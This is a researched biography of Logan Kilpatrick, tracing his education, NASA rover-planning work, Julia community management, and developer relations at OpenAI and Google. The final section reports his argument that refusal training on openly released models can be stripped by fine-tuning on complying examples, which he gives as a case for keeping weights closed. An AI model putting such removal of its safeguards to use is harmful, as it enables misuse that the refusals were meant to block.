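# Logan Kilpatrick: a professional biography, from the Julia language to OpenAI and Google Gemini

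## Who is Logan Kilpatrick, and what did he study and do before he became known?

Logan Kilpatrick is an American software engineer and product manager. He leads product for Google AI Studio and the Gemini API at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, according to AI Engineer's 2026 conference biography, *Logan Kilpatrick*. Google AI Studio is a web tool where people try Google's Gemini models, get access keys and build applications. The Gemini API (application programming interface) lets outside developers' software send requests to Google's models. Before joining Google, he led developer relations at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Before that, he was the community manager for Julia, a programming language for scientific and numerical computing first released in 2012. Julia is open source, so anyone may read, use and change its code.

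Developer relations is the work of helping outside programmers use a company's or project's tools and passing their complaints to the people who build them. Someone who does this work is called a developer advocate. Suppose a programmer's app sends customers' questions to an AI model, and every request starts failing with an error that reads only "limit exceeded". She asks about it on the company's forum, and the advocate replies that her account has hit a cap on requests per minute and posts code that waits and tries again. After the fifth such question, the advocate adds a page to the documentation and asks the engineers to make the error name the limit. One of the AI Studio updates that Kilpatrick co-wrote at Google similarly introduced clearer information on usage and rate limits.

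Much of a developer advocate's work is out of public view. Kilpatrick told the podcast Latent Space that most people picture the job as the content, events and conference talks they see on Twitter. Bouchard (2023), in *An Interview with OpenAI's Developer Advocate Logan Kilpatrick*, adds that the less visible work includes reporting users' problems inside the company and improving the documentation and examples.

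Three other terms come up often in his career. NumFOCUS is a US nonprofit that supports open-source scientific software, including NumPy, pandas, Jupyter and Julia. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches people in most intellectual work, though definitions vary. ASI (artificial superintelligence) means AI that far exceeds people in most of that work.

Stackforce's *Logan Kilpatrick*, an aggregator's profile that appears to reproduce his online CV, gives the fullest set of dates for his career. Documents from the time mostly agree with it to within a month or two. The CV lists him as starting as Julia's community manager in January 2020, and the Julia forum post *Welcome Logan as our new community manager* went up that February. The CV lists him as joining the NumFOCUS board in July 2021, while Kilpatrick gave the date as August 2021 in *Logan Kilpatrick*, a profile from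 2022.

| Dates on the CV | Post |
|---|---|
| Nov 2016 – Dec 2018 | Apple retail staff, Los Gatos, California |
| Nov 2017 – Dec 2020 | Intern, later also contractor, at NASA |
| Jan 2019 – Mar 2020 | Internships at Disney, Apple, Julia Computing and Beacon Biosignals |
| Jan 2020 – Jun 2023 | Community manager, then developer advocate, for Julia |
| Aug 2020 – Mar 2022 | Software engineer, then machine-learning engineer, at Apple |
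| Jul 2021 – Jan 2025 | NumFOCUS board member, president from April 2024 |
| Mar – Nov 2022 | Senior technology advocate at PathAI |
| May 2022 – Dec 2023 | Adviser to NASA on open science |
| Dec 2022 – Mar 2024 | Developer relations at OpenAI |
| Apr 2024 – present | Product manager for Google AI Studio and the Gemini API, in Google DeepMind since January 2025 |

### Education

Kilpatrick grew up in Chicago, according to AI Engineer. *Logan Kilpatrick*, a profile on The Org, a site that publishes company organisation charts, lists a diploma from Buffalo Grove High School. In an interview with freeCodeCamp, a nonprofit that teaches programming, he talked about his childhood in Illinois and his dreams of moving to Silicon Valley to work in technology. He began his higher education there at De Anza College, a community college in Cupertino, where he took computer science courses so that he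 could transfer to a university. His CV gives no dates for De Anza, but he started working at the Apple Store in nearby Los Gatos in November 2016.

He transferred to Harvard and likes to say that he graduated from it twice. His profiles list two degrees, a Bachelor of Liberal Arts and a Master of Liberal Arts. The Org puts both under "Extension Studies", with the bachelor's in computer science, earned cum laude, and the master's in digital media design. Lessie's *Logan Kilpatrick* has the same label, but it is another machine copy of his CV, so it isn't independent confirmation. The label refers to Harvard Extension School, which teaches mostly part-time and adult students. Unlike Harvard College, it admits students to its degrees largely on how well they do in its own courses. Most of his short biographies don't mention the Extension School by name.

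Kilpatrick probably received his bachelor's degree in 2020. In his speaker biography for JuliaCon that July, on pretalx's *Logan Kilpatrick*, he put himself in the "Harvard and Oxford class of 20'". He had his master's by the time Bouchard interviewed him in 2023.

Kilpatrick's CV lists an Undergraduate Advanced Diploma in IT System Analysis and Design from Oxford, dated January 2019 to January 2021. He studied for it alongside his Harvard courses and several jobs. AI Engineer's biography says he graduated "from Harvard and Oxford", which most readers would take to mean a degree from each, but the Oxford qualification is a diploma.

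The accounts differ on his other degrees. The Org lists a Master of Science from Northwestern University's Pritzker School of Law, as does a second profile on the same site, The Org's *Logan Kilpatrick*, but the Stackforce CV omits it. The show notes for his September 2021 appearance on an open-source podcast, Sustain's *Logan Kilpatrick and the Julia community* (2021), provide some support, describing him as a graduate student of "Software Engineering and Technology Law". A law-school master's would explain the technology law, but the software engineering is harder to place, since The Org gives the field of his Harvard master's as digital media design. His 2020 JuliaCon biography also lists "CU Boulder Class of 23'", meaning the University of Colorado, but no later profile mentions Boulder. He may have enrolled there and left, or finished something he no longer lists.

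Bouchard introduced Kilpatrick in 2023 as "now pursuing a PhD in Applied Machine Learning", without naming a university. Neither his CV, which goes up to his present job, nor the 2026 biography lists a PhD, completed or in progress. He was also running developer relations at OpenAI in 2023 and most likely dropped the PhD, but he has not publicly said what happened.

No university has publicly confirmed any of these qualifications, and all the profiles seem to draw on what Kilpatrick entered about himself. The two Harvard degrees and the Oxford diploma are the best supported, since they appear across the profiles and are consistent with what he wrote in 2020. The Northwestern degree is plausible, since one site lists it and a podcast's description is consistent with it.

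### Lunar-rover software at NASA

Kilpatrick's first technical job was at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley. According to his CV, he was a research intern with Ames and the Bay Area Environmental Research Institute from November 2017 to March 2018, writing software to interpret data from the GOES-16 weather satellite. In April 2018 he switched to the planning software for a Moon rover, the project his biographies usually mention.

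The rover was VIPER, the Volatiles Investigating Polar Exploration Rover, which was about the size of a golf cart. Volatiles are substances that turn easily to gas, and the most important one here is water ice. NASA wants to find volatiles on the Moon because they could be made into rocket propellant and support human life, while people staying there for long periods would otherwise need constant supplies from Earth (Andrews, 2024, *VIPER Rover*).

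Driving such a rover is partly a scheduling problem. It runs on sunlight in a region where the Sun sits low and long shadows move across the ground, so a route that works one day may strand the rover the next. NASA's tool for planning these routes is SHERPA, the System Health Enabled Real-time Planning Advisor. According to NASA, scientists enter the data, SHERPA maps out routes, and the operations team chooses among them. NASA wrote in a notice for SHERPA internships that engineers also used the system long before any launch to help select a landing site and improve the vehicle's design.

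According to his CV, Kilpatrick helped build SHERPA, "an online mission traverse planner" (a traverse is a rover's route), in Julia, the language his NASA team had introduced him to in 2018. The CV also lists the mathematics involved, Markov decision processes and their partially observable variety. A Markov decision process describes a problem by the states a system can be in, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. For a rover, the state might be its position, battery charge and the hour, and the actions might be to drive on, wait or drill. The planner looks for a policy, a rule that picks an action for every state, that maximizes the expected total reward. It can do this recursively, calculating the value of a state as the reward for the best action now plus the value of the states that may follow,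 each weighted by its probability. It would then choose a detour into shadow toward a promising patch of ice only if the potential reward outweighed, say, a one-in-twenty chance of a dead battery.

In the partially observable version, the planner has no direct access to the true state. For example, a wheel motor may be wearing out, but the team has only noisy readings. So the planner keeps a probability for each possible state and updates it as new readings arrive. The "system health" in SHERPA's name relates to these estimates.

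It is hard to tell how much of the software Kilpatrick wrote. The project predated him. Aerospace America traced SHERPA to a doodle made on a cafeteria napkin around 2014 by Edward Balaban, the NASA scientist who leads VIPER's strategic planning. According to the internship notice, someone in Kilpatrick's position might work on algorithms, graphical interfaces, test suites and software that explains the planner's results. The notice also describes the time commitment as negotiable, which would help explain why his CV shows the NASA job running until December 2020, through four other internships and into his first months as an engineer at Apple.

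In July 2024, after he had left, NASA announced that it intended to cancel the VIPER rover, citing the risk of further cost growth. Work on the rover's planning software was still going on in 2025.

### Internships, Apple and PathAI

The four other internships fell between January 2019 and March 2020, and some are better documented than others. His CV is the only source for the dates and content of the Disney internship. According to the CV, he spent January to June 2019 in the company's simulation and modeling group in Glendale, California, where he helped write a software model of a ride in C#, checked it against measurements from the industrial engineers, and used it to test changes that could let the ride carry more people. He also wrote a linear regression, a simple statistical model, to predict wind speeds. The account is specific enough to be believable, but Disney has published nothing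 to compare it with.

Kilpatrick's CV lists a software engineering internship from January to March 2020 at Beacon Biosignals, a company that analyses recordings of brain activity, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The Org also lists the company, but the two entries may well come from the same source, and neither describes what he did there. Just before the internship, he spent four months at Julia Computing, the company that Julia's creators founded.

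His history with Apple is longer and began at the Los Gatos store, where he rose from specialist to technical expert over two years. He returned in the summer of 2019 as a software intern on the team that tests Apple's retail apps, and built a system for automating tests of iPhone interfaces. By his own estimate, it could write 300 times as many test cases as an engineer in the same time. Apple hired him permanently in 2020. His CV and The Org give August as the start month, while his JuliaCon biography, which he supplied beforehand, gives October.

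The Org lists him as an applied machine learning engineer for his whole time at Apple, from August 2020 to March 2022. According to his CV, he spent the first eight months as a software engineer, helping to build and launch Xcode Cloud, Apple's service for building and testing apps on remote servers. He moved to machine learning in April 2021 and "trained computer vision models and deployed them into every Apple Store in the world". He does not explain what the models looked for. The "machine learning at Apple" in his later biographies therefore covers about eleven months of work.

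In March 2022 he left for PathAI, which applies machine learning to pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples. This job is better documented because others described it while he held it. DjangoCon US (2022) described him as a full-time senior technology advocate at PathAI, and CppCast's *Logan Kilpatrick*, a podcast biography, said he led the company's advocacy for machine learning and open source. His day job was now the same kind of work as his post with Julia. He stayed until November 2022, and then OpenAI hired him.

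### Teaching at Harvard and advice to NASA

Kilpatrick also taught at Harvard, in the Division of Continuing Education, which houses the Extension School. DjangoCon US, whose 2022 conference he chaired, said he taught Django, a Python framework for building websites. The course, which Harvard listed as CSCI E-33a, more broadly covered the design of web applications with Python, JavaScript and SQL (a database language), and students learned to write and use APIs.

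He was a teaching fellow, according to The Org. Harvard's *Syllabus* (2021), for the following term, lists Brian Yu as the instructor and describes weekly sections, small classes alongside the lectures, led by teaching fellows. Kilpatrick's section materials are in a public code repository. It was created on 7 September 2020, in the second week of the autumn course, and last changed in January 2021, according to Ecosyste.ms' *CSCI33A-Section*. He had finished his bachelor's degree at the same school that year. The Org's second profile is the only source for one more academic post, a senior fellowship at the Wharton School working with the professor Ethan Mollick on AI, which the CV omits.

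He returned to NASA as a volunteer. Transform to Open Science (TOPS) is a five-year NASA effort to spread open science, the practice of sharing data, code and results freely. NASA lists faster discoveries and broader participation among the programme's aims. In 2022 the programme set up a community panel and chose 15 members from almost 400 applicants.

At the first meeting, Kilpatrick explained his interest with a story from his internship, according to the transcript from NASA (2022). Interns at Ames finish by presenting a poster, after a round of meetings and approvals. He recalled that staff then told him it was "a federal crime" to photograph his own poster. He thought taxpayers should be able to see the work because they had funded it.

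At the June 2023 panel (transcript in NASA, 2023), Kilpatrick, who had been at OpenAI for half a year, mostly gave advice about reaching more people. TOPS wanted 20,000 researchers to earn a badge in open science. Kilpatrick asked why the goal was so low, and guessed that he could probably win over 20,000 people one at a time by 2027. Chelle Gentemann, who ran the programme, replied that NASA funds about 20,000 researchers in all. The figure was also about a third of the membership of the American Geophysical Union, and studies suggest that a culture starts to shift quickly once 25 or 30% of a community has changed its behaviour. She added that the badge required 12 hours of lessons.

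That last point is a difficulty for his estimate, because a conversation can persuade someone that open science is a good idea, but a course of that length takes a day and a half of work. Kilpatrick suggested putting the course on every platform that would carry it, such as edX, Udemy and Coursera. He also suggested approaching the 50 open-source projects that scientists use most, perhaps with a $1,000 donation to each, and asking them to display a badge on their GitHub pages with a link to the course. He said millions of people look at those pages, and he offered to add the badge to his own projects. He called the idea a "top of funnel mechanism", meaning a way to bring people to the course. Amanda Adams, who led communications for TOPS, said she had not heard that approach before and asked to discuss it further.

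## What did he do for the Julia programming language?

Julia's creators wanted to end what programmers call the two-language problem. A scientist can try out an idea quickly in a high-level language such as Python or R, but a heavy calculation may run too slowly there. Somebody then rewrites it in C++ or Fortran, which run fast but take longer to write, and any later improvement has to be made in both programs. In principle, a single Julia program can be both quick to write and fast enough for heavy calculations.

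That only helps people who can find out how to use the language. Python and R have decades of textbooks and answered questions. One Julia user complained in 2020 that a web search usually solved problems with Python or R, but for Julia it might find nothing, or an answer for an older version. In a 2021 funding proposal to Google, the Julia project reported more than 5,000 packages (add-on libraries) and 25 million downloads. It also conceded that it had no real guide for newcomers who wanted to contribute, and had implicitly expected them to know how open-source projects work.

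### Appointment and early plans

Kilpatrick started using Julia in 2018 in his job at NASA. In his farewell post, *Goodbye (and thank you) for now!*, he thanked Viral Shah, one of Julia's creators, and Avik Sengupta for taking a chance on him in late 2019. Shah and Sengupta announced him as community manager in February 2020 in *Welcome Logan as our new community manager*. They explained that the community had grown tremendously in two years and that the project now had "an increased focus on diversity and outreach".

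Kilpatrick said in his reply that his three priorities were to revamp and expand Julia Academy, which offers free online classes, to build programmes for students, and to find partners outside the community.

The Academy plan left the least evidence. He said the revamp had already started, but he did not mention it in his farewell post, and none of his articles on the community's site is about it.

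His work on the student programmes produced more, though the largest programme began before he was involved. In Google Summer of Code, Google pays students to write open-source software, and since 2019 Julia had paid for some extra students. In 2020 Google funded 16 Julia students, fewer than the project had asked for. *Julia Seasons of Contributions to supplement GSoC 2020* (Logan, Avik and Chris, 2020) announced that Julia would pay nine more students $2,000 each. The money came from donations and past conference surpluses. That year's JuliaCon had moved online and would probably lose its ticket income.

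He also opened applications for a scheme he had promised in February 2020. The Julia Language's *Julia Stack Overflow Fellow* describes a plan for six fellows to spend about five hours a week, for three to six months, posting questions with their own answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The reasoning was that Julia's documentation ranked poorly in search engines and Stack Overflow did not. Applicants sent samples to Kilpatrick. It is unclear how many fellows served, or whether the student club he promised alongside the scheme ever met.

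Major League Hacking, an organisation for student programmers, included Julia in the first round of a fellowship that paid students to contribute to open source. Google was already a partner through Summer of Code, and in 2020 Julia also joined Google's documentation programme.

### The 2020 documentation season

Google Season of Docs paid technical writers to work with open-source projects for a few months. Google capped the 2020 season at 50 projects worldwide and expected to give each organisation about two. Julia applied as an umbrella for many separate packages and expected four at most, according to its call for writers, *The Julia Language + Google Season of Docs 2020*. Julia got five, probably because Google's rules let the administrators hand out leftover places.

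Writers first talked to a project's mentors, which for Julia usually meant messaging them on Slack, a workplace chat service. The mentors could help refine the idea before the writer sent Google a proposal, due on 9 July. Google preferred applicants with some technical writing experience but did not require it. The Julia organisation then ranked the proposals, and Google published the final list. According to Dhillon and McKean (2020), who managed the programme at Google, mentors had four weeks from 17 August to introduce writers to the project and agree on goals with them. Writing started on 14 September and lasted three months, or five for a long project.

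Google paid each writer once, at the end, and only if the mentors passed the work. The project did not have to use the work. The amount depended on the writer's local cost of living. For the 2019 season, Google had adjusted a base of $6,000 by country, within a range of $2,400 to $6,600. Google put the average workload at 20 to 30 hours a week, so at the 2019 rates a three-month project would have paid very roughly $7 to $20 an hour.

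The Julia project took on three more writers under its own program, Julia Season of Docs. According to The Julia Language (2021), the only difference from Google Season of Docs was that the Julia project paid the writers directly. Kilpatrick and two colleagues announced all eight projects in *The Julia Language x GSoD x JSoD 2020*, and Julia's wrap-up the following spring listed four of them as complete.

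| What the writer was to document | Paid by | Planned length | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running Julia on graphics processors | Google | 3 months | No |
| Bayesian inference for Gaussian processes, a statistical method | Google | 3 months | Yes |
| Packages for scientific machine learning | Google | 5 months | Yes |
| LightGraphs, a package for analysing networks | Google | 5 months | No |
| Website of Flux, a machine-learning library | Google | 3 months | Yes |
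| Julia's extension for the VS Code editor | Julia | 3 months | No |
| JuliaIntervals, packages for interval arithmetic | Julia | 5 months | Yes |
| Automated speed tests for the scientific packages | Julia | 5 months | No |

Luca Ferranti, the only Julia-funded writer who finished, described the work in *Julia Season of Docs* (2021). Computers round most numbers slightly, and the errors can build up over a long calculation. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. If one length is between 1.9 and 2.1 metres and another is between 2.9 and 3.1, their sum must be between 4.8 and 5.2.

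Ferranti built a website with beginners' tutorials, worked applications, explanations of the theory and a reference for every function. He wrote each tutorial once, as a script that generated both the web page and an interactive notebook. His mentor, David P. Sanders, who helps maintain the packages, guided the project and commented on the site as it grew. Ferranti stayed on after the project to maintain the site.

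Kilpatrick helped run the season but is not among the six mentors thanked in the wrap-up. Half is a poor completion rate, and Julia did not publish why the other four were not completed. In its 2021 proposal, the project said it had learned to give writers a mentor for the writing as well as one for the subject, and that it would check in monthly. It asked for $6,000 for one writer to produce the missing contributor guide and $400 for each of two mentors. Elizaveta Semenova, who had written the Gaussian process material, returned for the 2021 season.

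### Documenting a machine-learning library

Kilpatrick's own role is clearest in the 2022 season, which he and two colleagues described in a paper. The project dealt with model documentation in MLJ (Machine Learning in Julia), a toolbox that gives users one common way to run models from many packages. Each package documented its own models, sometimes tersely and in no standard format. In *Case Study: Documenting machine learning models in a Julia ML framework*, Kilpatrick, Anthony Blaom and David Josephs report that Kilpatrick co-wrote the proposal, helped with recruitment and handled the administration. Blaom, MLJ's lead developer, managed the project and did most of the mentoring, and Josephs was the project's writer.

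They advertised on Slack, LinkedIn and Julia's public Discourse forum, and interviewed two candidates. Josephs knew data science well and Julia less well, but had just joined a company that used it. The timetable gave each package about a week, which was a mistake because some packages contain far more models than others. Four packages in the plan got no new documentation. Blaom also underestimated the reviewing, because a reviewer has to check every word of documentation and can't run tests on it as a programmer can with new code.

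The three authors call the project a success, which seems fair given how much documentation was written. Its effect on users is less certain. The Julia Language had aimed for 25% more traffic to the documentation and 10% more use of MLJ, but the case study gives no figure for either, and a user survey was still to come.

### The case for non-technical work

In his 2021 interview with Sustain, Kilpatrick said he wanted people to see non-technical contributions as a viable way into open source. He thought non-technical work had more gaps than the code did, and that much of it doesn't get done unless somebody volunteers. He also called such contributions "the pathway to making a code contribution".

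The documentation seasons partly support his view. Ferranti became a maintainer, and Josephs ended up adding code to MLJ to improve his examples. But both already had technical skills, so their experience is weak evidence of how someone with no programming background would do. The MLJ team also concluded that subject knowledge was among the most important things to look for in a writer.

### The argument over Slack

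Kilpatrick had less success in changing where Julia users talked. In October 2020 the forum post *#Helpdesk channel on Slack (proposal to close the channel)* announced that Slack's busiest Julia channel would close on 1 November. He appears to have written it, since one critic in the thread addresses him by name. Julia's Slack kept only the latest 10,000 messages, so good answers soon vanished. On Discourse they would stay public and appear in search engines, and their writers would get some credit.

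Many users objected. Some said that a quick question about a syntax error was not worth a permanent forum thread, and that people would just ask it in another Slack channel. One worried about people who dislike asking for help in public, and wanted the project to measure who was asking and how long they waited. Others resented having a decision imposed from above on a channel the community had created for itself.

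He answered that when one person has a question, others usually have it too, and that a searchable answer also helps people too shy to ask. He responded to the complaint about process by saying he had consulted several people he trusted, who had raised many of the same concerns. That was a weak reply, since it meant he had heard the objections and gone ahead without a public discussion. He then held off closing the channel.

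The next attempt was a bridge that copied questions from Slack to Discourse. In March 2021, Kilpatrick reported in *Bridging Slack's #Helpdesk and Discourse* that it had "been shut down indefinitely". The title of a related thread mentions a low opt-in rate.

He still held this view in September, when he told Sustain it was "100% evident" that Julia should not be using Slack, a tool built for corporations. He expected Discord and Zulip, two other chat services, to compete for communities like Julia's. In another forum debate, *Slack and the value of community heritage*, one user estimated that Julia's Slack was losing its whole history about every 12 days. Some people liked that because they could speak more freely. Even a committed Zulip user thought the community managers had no mandate to close Slack. It is still open, with over 15,000 members, but The Julia Language now asks them to take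 usage questions to Discourse, which was much of the aim of the 2020 proposal.

### Articles, the Forem and JuliaCon

Kilpatrick wrote beginner tutorials, news posts and advocacy, including an article on why Julia is the future of machine learning. One tutorial, from September 2022, is on splitting text and compares Julia's `split` function with `rsplit`, which starts from the end. Both cut "Hello.World.Test" into the same three words in the same order. Their results differ only if the programmer limits the number of pieces. With a maximum of two, `split` leaves "World.Test" whole and `rsplit` leaves "Hello.World" whole. He had asked about the result on Stack Overflow because it puzzled him.

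His advocacy is more uneven. In November 2022 he argued that quantum computing could be Julia's big break, citing a research paper about a Julia package for designing quantum algorithms and a new, still experimental package from Amazon. He admitted in the article that his understanding of the material was "very minimal". The two packages show that quantum programming in Julia is possible, but they are weak evidence that it will be the language's big break. His guide to Julia books, published a month earlier, is more useful because he reports what he disliked. He warned that the popular *Think Julia* was out of date and said he had found the mathematics in *Statistics with Julia* quite difficult. He also advertised pre-orders for *Julia Crash Course*, a book he co-wrote.

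Much of this appeared on the Julia Forem, a blogging site with social features that he launched in May 2022 after a six-month trial. Some users were wary of having another platform to check. In the launch post, *The Julia Forem is live*, he assured them that it would not replace Discourse, which remained the place for technical questions. When a reader compared it to R-bloggers, a site that collects posts about the R language, Kilpatrick replied in *The Julia Forem* (2022) that Julia had had an equivalent for eight years and that the new site added discussion. When the Forem went down in July 2023, a user reported it to him by name, although he had been at OpenAI for seven months.

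He gave two talks at JuliaCon 2022. One was a yearly update on diversity, with website statistics on users' countries, gender and age. In the other, he advised users on how to promote Julia, including what to avoid.

In another JuliaCon talk, Kilpatrick explained how to fine-tune GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, using a Julia package called OpenAI.jl. Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples of the output one wants. Julia is a small language, so GPT-3 had seen relatively little of it and often produced poor results. The programme gives no year for the talk, but it lists him under a title he took in 2022. The abstract includes no measure of how much the fine-tuning helped.

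### NumFOCUS, DjangoCon and departure

Kilpatrick dates his title of developer community advocate from January 2022. By then he also sat on the board of NumFOCUS, the nonprofit through which he worked for Julia. The board ratified him and two others by five votes to none, according to its minutes for *15 June 2021* (2021). The other two attended the 13 July meeting as members, but he was still a guest, so the August start he gave in his profile fits better than the July date on his CV. He later became the board's president, according to his CV and The Org.

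In March 2022 he joined the board of DEFNA, the foundation behind DjangoCon US, the conference he chaired that year.

He probably posted his farewell to the Julia forum around September 2023. His CV lists the Julia job as ending that June, and he wrote in the post that he had told Sengupta "a couple of months ago" that he was stepping down. He said he was leaving because of "how crazy things have been at OpenAI", which had made him less and less active in Julia over the previous six months. He planned to spend a two-week holiday finishing what he could, including articles and a book, and promised to come back when he had free time again.

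## What did he do at OpenAI, and why did he leave?

OpenAI took about six months to hire Kilpatrick. He told Habib, in *What is beyond OpenAI?*, that he began interviewing for a developer advocate post in June 2022. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API, but its main customers were companies that generated marketing copy, such as Jasper and Copy.ai. It wanted someone in San Francisco to show other developers what they could build. Kilpatrick had just moved back to Chicago, so he withdrew. Some months later OpenAI contacted him again and said he could work remotely.

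According to Bouchard, the application included a take-home task on tutorials for the GPT-3.5 API. Kilpatrick said he first used OpenAI's models while applying. His interviewers told him they had something far better that they couldn't show him yet, which turned out to be GPT-4. He found it hard to imagine what "better" would mean. Even after he joined and tried it in what he called clunky internal demos, he didn't really see the point until developers started building with it.

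Kilpatrick appears to have started at OpenAI on 5 December 2022. Cerebral Valley's *Our chat with OpenAI's Logan Kilpatrick (Pt. 1)*, an interview from early 2024, says in its introduction that he joined in November 2022, but it also reproduces his post from 5 December, in which he wrote "today is my first day". That date matches his CV. It also fits his frequent recollection that ChatGPT reached one million users on his first day, since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November and it took five days to reach that number.

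### The first developer advocate

Kilpatrick was OpenAI's first developer advocate. The company had hired him to get developers interested, but they were already interested by the end of his first day, and serving them all was harder. He recalled that seven or eight people ran the whole API platform, including one product manager and a few engineers. At a staff retreat in his first few months, everyone who worked on getting the technology to customers, from sales to support, fit in one room of about 30 people.

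In early 2024 he told Scaling DevTools, a podcast about products for programmers, that he spent roughly 20% of his time on documentation, 20% talking to developers, 20% answering colleagues' questions and at least a quarter on launches. He also ran the developer forum. Another podcast, *Developer Relations 101 with Logan from OpenAI*, includes hackathons, events and the ChatGPT plugin store in his work.

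He put documentation first because an excellent model is no use to a developer who can't work out how to call it. Some of the material already existed, but in the wrong place. Two colleagues, Ted and Boris, had written much of the OpenAI Cookbook, a public collection of worked examples, but the official documentation didn't connect to it. Advice on rate limits was in the help centre, where few developers would look. Kilpatrick said in his first public interview in the job, Latent Space's *ChatGPT, GPT4 hype, and Building LLM-native products*, that his role was to help get such material into the documentation, and he declined credit for writing it.

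One update from that time warned developers that the same request could produce different answers. Programmers expect an API to return the same result for the same input unless the data has changed. A language model picks each next word from a list of likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely word. But small rounding differences in the graphics processors' arithmetic can change which of two almost equally likely words ranks first, and everything after that word may then differ too. Kilpatrick admitted that a colleague had to explain this to him.

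By early 2024, every page of the documentation from a year earlier had gone, because the products had changed so much. Kilpatrick had written most of the replacement himself, but he criticized it for being nearly all text, with few diagrams or videos, and for being written as if every reader were a developer.

Kilpatrick also dealt with users' complaints. In late 2023, many users wrote to him that GPT-4 had become lazy, believing he could fix it. He couldn't change a model, so he passed the feedback to the teams that could, and OpenAI released an updated version in January 2024. Other requests waited because OpenAI had put new models ahead of improvements to the platform that year. Developers had wanted to see their usage separately for each API key (the code that identifies an application to OpenAI), and the engineers finished that feature only around 20 December 2023. Kilpatrick thought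 putting new models first had been the right choice, though in the same answer he called such choices "bad trade offs".

Several outlets called him OpenAI's head of developer relations. That slightly overstates his role in his last months there, since by early 2024 he reported to a manager, Romain Huet, and said the company was only just reaching the point where it could build a team. For most of his time there, he seems to have been responsible for developer relations because hardly anyone else was doing it.

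### From plugins to the GPT Store

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Kilpatrick said that few startups had built on GPT-3.5, and most of those did copywriting, but that GPT-4 let startups take on almost any kind of problem. The same month, OpenAI introduced plugins, which let ChatGPT use outside services. With a travel company's plugin, for example, ChatGPT could look up flights that were not in its training data. To make a plugin, a developer needed a working API, a machine-readable description of it, and a file, hosted at a web address, that listed where ChatGPT could find everything.

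That excluded people who could not program. At DevDay, its first developer conference, in November 2023, OpenAI announced GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users could customise by describing what they wanted. Kilpatrick's example was Planty, a GPT for looking after houseplants, which required no code. The GPT Store opened on 10 January 2024, with search, rankings and a plan to pay American makers according to how much people used their GPTs. He worked on the launch, including appeals from makers whose GPTs OpenAI had taken down.

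He called the store's launch "incredible" within weeks of its opening, which was too soon for the praise to mean much. He was more careful in February, when the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky asked him how companies were using GPTs, and said there were probably no good public success stories yet, according to the transcript in Fireflies' *Lenny's Podcast*.

DevDay also introduced the Assistants API, which was meant to save developers a tedious job. Kilpatrick explained it as the third stage in a progression:

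- With the original completions API, a developer sent some text, such as "my name is", and the model continued it.
- With chat completions, the developer sent an instruction and a list of messages, and the model wrote the next reply. The application had to store the conversation and decide which parts to send again each time.
- With the Assistants API, OpenAI stored the conversation as a "thread". The application only had to add new messages and say which assistant should answer.

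A user could therefore ask a general assistant a question, then pass the same thread to one that specialised in life advice. This is convenient, but it makes the application more dependent on OpenAI, which now stores the conversation. Kilpatrick acknowledged the appeal of independent tools such as LangChain and LlamaIndex, which let developers switch between model providers.

He also thought DevDay was useful because an annual event gives developers a date to plan around, as Apple's does, and OpenAI had learned that it shouldn't surprise them with new releases. Some startups still feared that OpenAI would copy their products. He told Rachitsky that anyone building a general-purpose assistant should expect to compete with OpenAI, but that OpenAI would not build specialised products such as an AI sales agent. He gave Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, as an example of a safer business.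 A year earlier he had told Latent Space more bluntly that companies that merely resold the API would not succeed.

### Two models joined by text

Kilpatrick also gave a talk at the AI Engineer Summit with Simón Fishman, an OpenAI engineer. The talk, *See, Hear, Speak, Draw* (2023), was about combining models that each handled a different medium. Their main demonstration connected GPT-4V, which could interpret pictures, and DALL·E 3, which could draw them from written descriptions, in a loop.

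GPT-4V first described a real image, and DALL·E 3 drew a new image from that description. The next step is to compare the two images, revise the description and draw again. Suppose the original shows a red boat beside a wooden pier, but the first description mentions only the boat. Comparing the images will show that the new one has no pier, and the second description can include it.

Only text passed between the models, so a developer could read each description and see where an error came in. This also limited the result, because a paragraph can't record the exact position and shade of everything in a picture. The second demonstration also used speech transcription, to turn a video into an article. The two presenters finished by discussing more unified models that would handle several media themselves.

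### Paying for AGI, and preparing for agents

People sometimes asked Kilpatrick why OpenAI, whose stated mission is to make AGI that benefits everybody, spent so much effort on products. In Cerebral Valley's *Our chat with OpenAI's Logan Kilpatrick (Pt. 2)*, he said that ChatGPT and the API made money to buy the graphics processors needed to train what would eventually become AGI, and that they also let many people use the technology. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company could instead spend five years in a closed laboratory and then make AGI. Kilpatrick thought that might be true, but that products made success far more likely.

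The two reasons conflict on price, since a cheaper product reaches more people but earns less from each request. Kilpatrick said OpenAI's priority was not to make as much money as possible, and pointed to its price cuts. Its newest embedding model could process 62,000 pages of text for a dollar. (An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that software can find passages on similar subjects.) Even with lower prices, the maker of a free app that suddenly became popular could face a $10,000 bill. Kilpatrick liked the idea of a "sign in with OpenAI" button that would charge each user a few cents instead, and asked developers to hold the company to account if it didn't build one.

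His other main interest was agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and he saw GPTs as a first attempt at them. According to Lenny's Newsletter's *Inside OpenAI*, he expected people to be able to ask an agent to spend several hours on a blog post, with references and case studies, and report back when finished.

He thought this would require changes to the internet as well as better models. Websites are built for people, and he doubted that they could cope with "20 billion agents running around loose and clicking on buttons". One solution was to give agents a separate way to access each site. A shop could, for instance, offer agents a plain list of products and prices, while human customers kept using the ordinary pages. He also expected the next generation of models to deal better with broken pages and unusual cases, which people often work around but GPT-4 often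 did not.

### Against releasing the most capable models

Kilpatrick told Cerebral Valley that open source "runs deep in my blood", and mentioned his years with Julia and his advice to NASA, but he defended OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-4 closed. He argued that safety training can be undone once a model is openly released. A developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a crime, but anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it processes information) can remove the refusals by fine-tuning it on examples where it complies. If the model is available only through an API, the company keeps the weights and can cut off customers who misuse it.

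He said he would change his view if nobody could undo the safety work on open models, and that this might become possible. Until then, he thought harmful use was very likely and would become a bigger problem as the models became more capable.

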